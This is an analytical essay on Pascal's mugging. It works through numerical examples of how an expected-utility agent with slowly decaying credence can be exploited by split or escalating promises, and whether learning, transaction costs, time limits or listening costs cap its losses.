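An agent that counts past promises can still ignore future ones. Suppose that, under the proportional version of the model, a mugger asks for 90 cents and then 10 cents, promising $1,000,000 each time. The first promise is worth $1 by itself, so an agent that considers only the present request and the promises it already holds will accept. The second promise then adds 50 cents of value, so the agent accepts that too. In total, it pays $1 for promises worth $1.50.

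An agent that knew about both requests would refuse the first. The second promise would then be the only one in the account and worth $1. The agent would pay 10 cents for it, for an expected gain of 90 cents instead of 50.

Planning of this kind requires the agent to know something about what will be offered. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* agreed that a known, finite number of rounds can be treated as one choice, but doubted that this always works when the agent doesn't know what will end the series. A mugger has no reason to say which request is his last. The agent can apply the cap without knowing what comes next, by adding up what the mugger has promised so far.

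### Learning from broken promises

So far the agent has had no chance to see whether the mugger pays. Suppose instead that each reward is due before the next request, so the agent sees every default as it happens.

In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Branwen completes his case for proportional decay by considering a series of muggings. His agent may start with too much trust and accept some of them. But each time the mugger fails to deliver, the constant that measures the agent's trust shrinks, until the agent starts refusing. He concludes that the agent's losses are finite, so the constant's starting value doesn't matter.

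Suppose the agent's credence halves after each default. The first promise has an expected reward of $1,000, and the price is always $5. If the mugger repeats the same promise, its expected reward falls to $500, then $250, and so on. The expected reward is about $7.81 at the eighth request and about $3.91 at the ninth, so the agent pays eight times and loses $40.

If the size of the promise doesn't affect the agent's credence, the mugger can keep it paying by doubling the promise after each default. The expected reward stays at $1,000, and the agent pays $5 each time until it runs out of money. If its credence falls as the inverse square root of the promise, the mugger has to quadruple the promise instead. If its credence falls in inverse proportion to the promise, the agent stops after the eighth payment whatever the mugger promises.

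Branwen's claim is therefore right for an agent that combines proportional decay with quick learning. Even a mugger who sets each price just below what the request is worth to the agent can take at most $1,000 + $500 + $250 + …, or $2,000. The starting level of trust still matters, because an agent that began with twice as much trust could lose twice as much money.

The claim fails more seriously if credence rises with the price, as in the formula s × c/R that fits Branwen's description. An agent with s = 1.1 accepts a request at any price. The mugger's first default may teach the agent to refuse every later request, but that doesn't limit the size of earlier payments, and the mugger may already have asked for everything the agent owns.

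### How fast a sceptic should learn

Halving is only one way to learn. An agent could also treat the mugger like a coin of unknown bias that keeps each promise with some fixed but unknown probability. A common way to represent such uncertainty is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters behave like imaginary past counts, here of kept and broken promises. With parameters of 1 and 999,999, the agent begins as if it had seen the mugger keep one promise in a million. After n defaults, its credence in the next promise is

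1 / (1,000,000 + n).

The mugger promises $10^9 for $5. The first promise is again worth $1,000, but it now takes a million defaults to halve the agent's credence. The agent keeps paying until its credence falls to 1 in 200 million, by which point it has lost roughly $995 million over about 199 million payments.

When the promise is no longer large enough to persuade the agent, the mugger can raise it slightly. Each further default adds 1 to the fraction's denominator, so he only has to add about $5 to his billion-dollar promise each time to keep the agent paying.

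Given its own beliefs, this agent was unlucky. Before the first request, it thought there was about a 99.5 per cent chance that the mugger would keep at least one of the first 199 million promises, because it treated them as independent draws, much like rolls of the casino's die.

Another agent could start with the same credence of one in a million but believe that the mugger keeps either all his promises or none. After one default, this agent never pays him again, however much he promises, so it loses only $5. Both agents give the first promise the same chance of being kept. The difference in their losses, $5 versus $995 million, comes entirely from how they think the promises are connected.

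The second agent is too certain for real cases, because the mugger can blame a default on an accident. If the agent allows for such excuses, its credence falls sharply but not to zero, and the mugger can again try a much larger promise.

An agent can't assume that every broken promise counts against the next mugger, because defaults may raise its credence that the next one will deliver. Branwen imagines a perverse god who holds most of the universe's utility and sends out many muggers, exactly one of whom will deliver. If there are a thousand muggers, the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of delivering, but after 990 defaults the next has a 1 in 10 chance. Branwen thinks the argument is weak, since one can equally imagine a prize that may never be awarded and becomes less likely as the deadline approaches.

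Learning also comes too late for requests the mugger makes before the first due date, such as Branwen's 100 billion tiny ones. Only the account of total promises protects the agent against those. If the agent halves its credence the next day, Branwen's mugger can return and ask for half as much each time.

### Paying to find out

An agent that looks ahead will consider what it may learn from a payment as well as the reward. *Should I pay for more information?* (2026) works through a simpler case, in which a buyer decides whether to buy extra flips of a coin before betting that it will land heads. The buyer works backwards, first deciding whether they would bet after each possible result of the extra flips, then using those decisions to value the flips.

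Judging the mugger's requests as a series can make the agent pay when it would otherwise refuse. Suppose he charges $5 for each promise of $4 million and, if he delivers, does so before asking again. The agent assigns a one-in-a-million probability to his keeping every promise and the remaining probability to his keeping none. One promise has an expected value of $4, so an agent that considers only the present request refuses.

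Now suppose the agent expects ten such requests. If the mugger delivers the first reward, the agent will know he is honest, and it can profit from the other nine requests. If he doesn't, the agent will stop paying, having lost only $5. The chance of receiving all ten rewards is worth about $40, so the agent makes the first payment.

This agent loses $5 to each liar, while the shortsighted agent would lose nothing. A liar can also raise his first price by claiming he will return many more times, because offering future bargains makes the promise larger. If the agent believes in a thousand future visits as readily as in ten, the chance of all those rewards is worth about $4,000 to it. The agent could then pay almost that much for the first promise, provided later prices stay at $5.

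### Rewards the agent never sees

The mugger can avoid all this by promising outcomes that the agent cannot check. After paying the mugger in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, the agent sees nothing that would show whether the mugger spared 3^^^^3 people or those people never existed. Similarly, the agent cannot check a promise of happiness in an afterlife before it dies.

Conditionalizing explains why the agent doesn't learn. Evidence lowers its credence in the mugger only if that evidence is more likely when he is lying than when he is honest. If he promised a reward for tomorrow, an empty doorstep is much more likely if he lied. If he promised a reward in another world, the agent is certain to see an empty doorstep either way. With a credence of p that he is honest, its new credence is

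p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p.

The result is the same after one payment or a million.

The agent can still learn something from the kind of promise the mugger chose. A liar has good reason to prefer rewards that nobody can check. Suppose nine in ten liars would promise such a reward, but only one in ten honest muggers would. Hearing that promise should then divide the agent's odds that the mugger is honest by nine. This helps only once, because the agent learns nothing new about the mugger's preference from a second promise of the same kind.

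The mugger's return may also be evidence that he is lying. If a genuine visitor from another world would be only half as likely as a liar to come back for another $5, each extra visit roughly halves the agent's small credence that he is genuine, even though the agent has never seen him break a promise. In the earlier example, the agent would then stop after eight payments unless the mugger raised his promises. But he can avoid this by explaining at the start that he will need a hundred payments, because the agent would then expect an honest visitor to keep returning too.

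Once neither the outcomes nor the mugger's behaviour gives the agent new evidence, it has to rely on its original credence and its record of what he has promised. The area under S is then the most it can lose to him over the whole series. Under slow decay, that area keeps growing as he promises more, and the agent never sees a broken promise that would give it a reason to stop paying.

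## Whether a cost on every payment can cap the total

Even a perfect account of the mugger's promises leaves out the time and attention it takes to hand over a penny, and the fee a bank may charge to move it. If every payment has some overhead like this, very small requests aren't worth accepting, and splitting should stop working.

### Payments too small to bother with

Branwen's splitting argument assumes that making a payment costs nothing beyond the amount paid. In both his LessWrong post in *open thread may 2010 part 2* (2010) and *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the agent weighs each request's expected reward only against its price, even when that price is a fraction of a penny.

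It isn't clear who first suggested a transaction cost as an answer to these exploits. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how it would work against a mugger, so the calculations in the rest of this section follow only from the definitions. Two forum discussions of money pumps contain related ideas.

*Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* argues that an agent with circular preferences might be safe because each swap is worth less to it than the smallest payment anyone can collect. An exploiter can charge less than the smallest coin, on average, by using a lottery in which the agent pays $1 with some low probability. But the exploiter needs a physical way to produce that probability, and nobody could flip enough coins to produce a chance of one in Graham's number.

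This doesn't help against Branwen's mugger, whose slivers are large by comparison. To raise $20 from 100 billion requests, he needs a fifty-millionth of a cent from each. He can get that on average by asking for about a 1 in 50 million chance of a penny, which takes 26 coin flips to generate.

*Real-world examples of money-pumping?* offers possible reasons why clear cases are so hard to find, including that the gain on each transaction is usually too small to be worth the trouble. Making a payment can easily take more than a penny's worth of time. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, a minute is worth 50 cents.

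### Adding the cost to the account

As before, S(t) is the agent's credence that the mugger can and will deliver at least t dollars in total. A request that promises r dollars and brings the running total to t is worth r × S(t). If each payment costs the agent k on top of the price c, it accepts when

r × S(t) > c + k.

All the requests together are worth no more than the area under S up to the total promised. Call this area A. If the agent makes n payments, then

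(sum of the prices) + n × k < A.

The agent therefore makes fewer than A/k payments, and the mugger can't collect what the agent spends on costs. But A limits the agent's total loss, including both prices and costs, and k doesn't change A. If A is infinite, this inequality sets no limit, and the result depends on how quickly the agent's credence falls.

The figures below use the same curve as before, q × (t₀/t)^a for t above t₀, with q set to one in a million and t₀ to $1,000,000. A promise of exactly t₀ is therefore worth q × t₀, or $1.

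### Fast decay

With a = 2, the agent can't lose more than $2, even if making a payment has no added cost. Without that cost, however, the mugger can make any number of requests by asking for less each time. Adding a cost of 10 cents per payment limits the agent to fewer than 20 payments, however low the prices, because each payment uses up more than 10 cents of the $2.

The cost also limits how much the mugger can usefully promise. No request can be worth more than t × S(t), the value of a single promise of the whole total. Under fast decay, this value shrinks as the total grows, and with a = 2 it falls to 10 cents at $10 million. The agent refuses any request that would take the total beyond $10 million. If the mugger asks for a cent each time and makes each promise just large enough to be accepted, he gets 14 payments. The agent loses 14 cents to him and $1.40 in costs.

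All this assumes the agent keeps an account. Branwen's fast-decay agent judges each request alone and gives a promise of R dollars a credence of 1/R². It expects 2 cents from a promise of $50, so an added cost of 2 cents per payment would make it refuse to pay a penny for that promise. The mugger can then promise $10, which the agent values at 10 cents. The agent accepts 2,000 times and loses $20 to the mugger and $40 in costs, three times what it would have lost without them.

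### Proportional decay

With a = 1, a single promise of any total above $1,000,000 is worth exactly $1, and no request is worth more. The agent therefore never pays if k is at least $1 or, more generally, at least q × t₀.

If k is lower, the length of the series depends on the size of the promises. Suppose the mugger asks for one cent each time and making the payment costs the agent another 10 cents. If the mugger promises $1,000,000 each time, the ninth request is worth just over 11 cents and the tenth is worth 10, so the agent stops after nine payments. Without the 10-cent cost, it would make 99.

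He does better if each request multiplies the running total by a constant factor m. A request that raises the total from t/m to t is worth

(t − t/m) × q × t₀/t = q × t₀ × (1 − 1/m).

The total t cancels out, so every request is worth the same to the agent. With m at 1.15, each one is worth 13 cents, more than the 11 cents the agent needs. After the first million, the mugger promises $150,000, then $172,500, and the agent keeps paying as long as he keeps asking. After a thousand requests, it has lost $10 to him and $100 in costs, and his promises total more than 10^66 dollars.

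In general, as long as c + k is below q × t₀, the mugger succeeds with any factor above

1 / (1 − (c + k)/(q × t₀)).

At a cost of 90 cents and a price of one cent, he has to multiply the total by a little over 11 each time. A higher cost makes him promise larger amounts, but this doesn't stop him because he doesn't have to deliver the money. With a cost of 50 cents, his best way to take $100 is to charge 31 cents and multiply the total by about 5.4 each time. The promises then come to about 10^238 dollars, compared with 10^49 without a cost.

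The cost per payment that would prevent any exploitation depends on how much the agent trusts the exploiter at the start. If the agent gives every total up to a billion dollars the same one-in-a-million chance, the cost would have to be $1,000 per payment.

A cost on every payment would stop the agent from making many worthwhile purchases. Even at $1 per payment, it would have to give up anything whose value to it exceeded the price by less than $1, which probably includes most cups of coffee. The agent could apply the cost only to payments to suspicious strangers, but it would then have to decide who is suspicious, the same problem it would face if it refused to pay them.

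### Slow decay

With a = 1/2, a single promise of t dollars is worth √t/1,000 dollars for any t above a million. This value grows without limit, so a large enough promise can outweigh any cost. A promise of slightly more than 10^12 dollars covers a $1,000 cost plus a penny for the mugger, and one of slightly more than 10^18 dollars covers a $1,000,000 cost plus the penny. Each time the cost doubles, the mugger has to promise about four times as much.

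A cost can still make a great difference if the mugger doesn't respond to it. Suppose he asks for a cent each time and always promises $10^9. By request number n, the promises total n × 10^9 dollars, so that request is worth

10^9 × 10^-6 × √(10^6 / (n × 10^9)) = 31.62/√n dollars.

If making a one-cent payment has no extra cost, the agent's expected gain from each payment stays above a cent for about 10 million payments, which bring the mugger $100,000. If making each payment costs the agent another $1, the expected gain has to stay above $1.01, which it does for only 980 payments. The mugger can get the lost payments back by promising a larger reward.

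| Promise per request | Payments if paying is free | Payments at a cost of $1 | Paid to the mugger | Spent on costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^9 | 10 million | 980 | $9.80 | $980 |
| $10^12 | 10 billion | 980,000 | $9,800 | $980,000 |
| $10^15 | 10 trillion | 980 million | $9.8 million | $980 million |

For a promise of any size, the cost divides the number of payments by about 10,000. But the number of payments also grows in proportion to the promise, so a promise 10,000 times as large cancels the reduction. The agent is then worse off than it was without the cost, because it makes as many payments as before and spends a hundred times as much on each.

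These figures overstate how well the cost protects the agent, because the mugger asks for only a cent. The first promise of $10^9 is worth $31.62 to the agent, so he could have asked for $30. The next table shows how much he can collect if he sets every request just below the most the agent will pay. In each row, his promises total $10^12, divided equally among the requests.

| Number of requests | Most he can collect if paying is free | Most he can collect at a cost of $1 |
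|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $999 |
| 100 | $1,859 | $1,759 |
| 1,000 | $1,954 | $954 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,999 | Nothing |

If payments carry no cost, the exploiter gains the most by making as many small requests as possible. If each payment costs the agent $1, a million requests bring him nothing, because even the first is worth only $1. A hundred requests still bring him almost nine-tenths of the most he could get without the cost. If he makes a single request, the cost reduces his gain by only $1.

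A fixed cost per payment can't cap the total under slow decay. It deters splitting, which needs many payments, but not escalation, which needs only one. A single promise of 10^18 dollars is worth a million dollars to this agent, so the mugger can take almost a million dollars in one payment, on which the fixed cost is only $1.

Baumann grants that Pascal should take the deal if Pascal's credence falls more slowly than the offers grow, but he thinks such situations are rare, citing ordinary experience with stockbrokers and used-car dealers. That experience is good evidence about people whose means are known to be limited, but much weaker evidence about someone who claims to have magic powers. As the Yudkowsky example showed, simplicity priors also assign that person's largest promises far more credence than Baumann would.

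A ceiling on utility would make the cost more effective. If no outcome were worth more than $10^12 to the agent, no request could be worth more than $1,000, so a cost of $1,000 per payment would stop the mugger even under slow decay.

### Paying by lottery

A mugger can also avoid most of the cost without promising more. The lottery that *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* uses to collect very small payments also means that the agent rarely has to pay.

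Instead of asking for a cent, the mugger asks the agent to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay $10. The agent still pays a cent per request on average, but if the $1 cost comes from the act of paying, the agent bears it only once in a thousand requests, so it averages a tenth of a cent. The threshold for accepting a request therefore falls from $1.01 to 1.1 cents. In the series of $10^9 promises, the number of accepted requests rises from 980 to about 8.3 million. The agent makes about 8,300 actual payments, losing around $83,000 to the mugger and $8,300 to fees.

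Keeping a tab has much the same effect. The mugger writes down a cent for each promise the agent accepts and collects the money after every thousand promises. Shops and phone companies already save on fees this way, and the practice isn't suspicious.

With either method, the agent still has to think about each request. If that takes a minute, 8.3 million requests would take almost 16 years of nonstop work.

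### Costs that grow with the promise

A cost that rises fast enough with the promise could stop escalation. With a = 1/2, a promise four times as large is worth twice as much, so the cost would have to at least double each time the promise quadrupled, however large the promises became.

The effort of reading a promise rises too slowly with the promise's size to cap the total loss. At a cent a digit, a promise of 10^18 dollars costs 19 cents to read and is worth a million dollars to the agent. A tax on rewards doesn't work either, because the agent pays it only if the reward arrives. If the government took 90 per cent, the mugger could make up for it by promising 100 times as much.

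A charge that the agent pays in advance, in proportion to the promise, would work. Let the charge be a fraction f of the promised reward. The agent then accepts when r × S(t) − f × r is above c, which is the same as

r × (S(t) − f) > c.

With f at one in ten million, the agent would pay 10 cents to accept a promise of $1,000,000. Its credence falls to one in ten million when the promises total $100 million, and it refuses every promise after that. Over the whole series, the mugger can collect at most $9 and the charges come to at most $10.

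It is hard to think of a real cost that works like this. People do spend more on checking a house than on checking a second-hand book, but nobody has to spend $100 billion before accepting a promise of 10^18 dollars. The agent could act as if it had to pay such a cost, but the formula shows that this amounts to subtracting f from its credence in every promise and refusing whenever the result is zero or less. This is effectively a threshold for small probabilities, with the same problem of where to set it and the same weakness to someone who sells unlikely promises in a bundle.

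An agent could instead raise its estimate of the harm from paying each time the mugger promises more. This may sometimes be justified, since an extravagant promise can be evidence that the mugger is dangerous to deal with. But to stop him, the estimate has to rise enough to offset every number he names, and he can name a larger one after the agent has run out of reasons to raise the estimate.

### Running out of money and time

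Paying the same price reduces the agent's utility more as the agent gets poorer. Suppose an agent's utility from money is the natural logarithm of its wealth in dollars. It starts with $1,000, and the mugger repeatedly asks for $20 in return for a promise of happiness worth 0.1 units of utility in expectation.

Losing the first $20 lowers the agent's utility by ln(1,000/980), or about 0.02 units, so it pays. When it has $220 left, losing $20 lowers its utility by 0.095 units, and it still pays. At $200, the loss would be 0.105 units, and it refuses. By then it has made 40 payments and has a fifth of its money left, so rising marginal utility does limit how much a mugger who never changes his offer can take.

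If the agent's credence falls as the inverse square root of the promised happiness, the mugger can restart the payments by promising about 11 per cent more. He can also ask for everything except the last cent. The agent would then lose about 9.9 units of utility, 99 times the expected value of the original promise, so the mugger has to promise roughly 10,000 times as much happiness. Only the last cent is safe, because the agent's utility is logarithmic in its wealth and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

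Time limits the number of payments more strictly than a cost on each one does. The agent in Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* can make about 1.9 billion deals in 60 years, at one a second. At a cent each, the payments would total about $19 million, so a human lifespan alone wouldn't save most people from ruin.

No one could keep up a rate of one deal a second. A commenter on *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* guesses that a person makes only a few thousand choices a day that an exploiter could use. At 3,000 a day, Branwen's 2,000 penny requests would take two-thirds of a day, but his 100 billion slivers would take about 91,000 years. A computer program that answered a million requests a second would finish them in about 28 hours.

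Like a fixed cost, a time limit restricts how many payments the agent can make but not how large each one can be. A mugger who has only one minute with the agent will ask for everything at once.

### What the requests cost the mugger

Another argument in the discussion of money pumps is that the exploiter also has to spend time and effort finding a loop in someone's preferences, and can go round it only a few times before the victim notices and changes. If that effort is worth more than those few rounds bring in, the exploiter makes no profit. A commenter adds that successful exploiters run out of victims, who either go broke or catch on. The commenter's example is Swoopo, an auction site that charged people for each bid and whose customers seem to have gradually left as they realised what was happening.

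A mugger needs much less effort to find a target, since he doesn't have to look for a flaw in the agent's preferences. He can target any agent with unbounded utility and slowly falling credence, and he can make the same speech to everyone. He mainly spends the time it takes to ask.

If each request costs the exploiter 2 cents, he has to ask for more than 2 cents to make a profit. This only rules out splitting the total into payments of 2 cents or less. In the series of $10^9 promises, he can still ask for $30 at the first request and make $29.98.

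A mugger who only wants to do harm doesn't need a profit. Suppose each request costs him 10 cents, and he makes the 980 one-cent requests. He spends $98 and gets back $9.80, so he loses $88.20. The agent loses $989.80, of which $980 is transaction costs. The mugger has done about $11 of damage for each dollar he lost. The agent's transaction cost makes this possible, because without it the agent would have lost only $9.80 on the same payments.

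A mugger may also want the time and attention that the agent spends on each payment. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests that exploiters may collect their gains as time, affection, attention or status instead of money. If this mugger wants an audience, he gains from the hours the agent spends considering his promises, and asks for pennies only as a pretext.

### The cost of listening

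So far, k has been a cost the agent avoids by refusing. A transfer fee fits this description, but much of the time and attention a request takes does not, because the agent has already used it by the time it knows the price and the promise.

This changes the acceptance rule. Suppose listening costs the agent 50 cents and paying costs it 10 cents on top of the price. By the time the agent chooses, it has already borne the cost of listening, so it should accept any promise worth more than the price plus 10 cents. If it also counts the 50 cents, it will turn down some offers that are worth accepting by its own estimates.

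The agent loses time listening to requests even when it refuses them. Hearing and refusing a thousand requests takes $500 worth of its time. Automatic payment can bring transfer fees close to zero, but someone still has to work out whether a promise is worth its price.

Some people enjoy the exchange, which makes the cost negative. In *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*, Mowshowitz says a man who tore open the sky would have given him more than five dollars' worth of entertainment, and counts this as another reason to pay. A commenter in the money-pump discussion has a mother who sometimes takes $40 to a casino and feeds it into slot machines a nickel at a time. If she never won, she would happily make 800 payments in a row, and her loss would stop at $40 because that is all she brings.

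To avoid the cost of listening, the agent has to decide whether to hear a stranger before it knows what he will say. That decision can be easy under proportional decay. With the figures used here, no promise is worth more than $1, so the agent can refuse to listen to any stranger if listening costs at least $1.

Under slow decay, no fixed cost of listening is high enough to always deter the agent. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next stranger will promise it 10^18 dollars for $20. If that promise is worth a million dollars to the agent after allowing for doubt, the chance of hearing it is worth almost $1,000, so the agent will give up a minute of its time to listen. If listening cost $1,000 instead, a 1 in 1,000 chance of hearing a slightly larger promise would be enough to make the agent listen.
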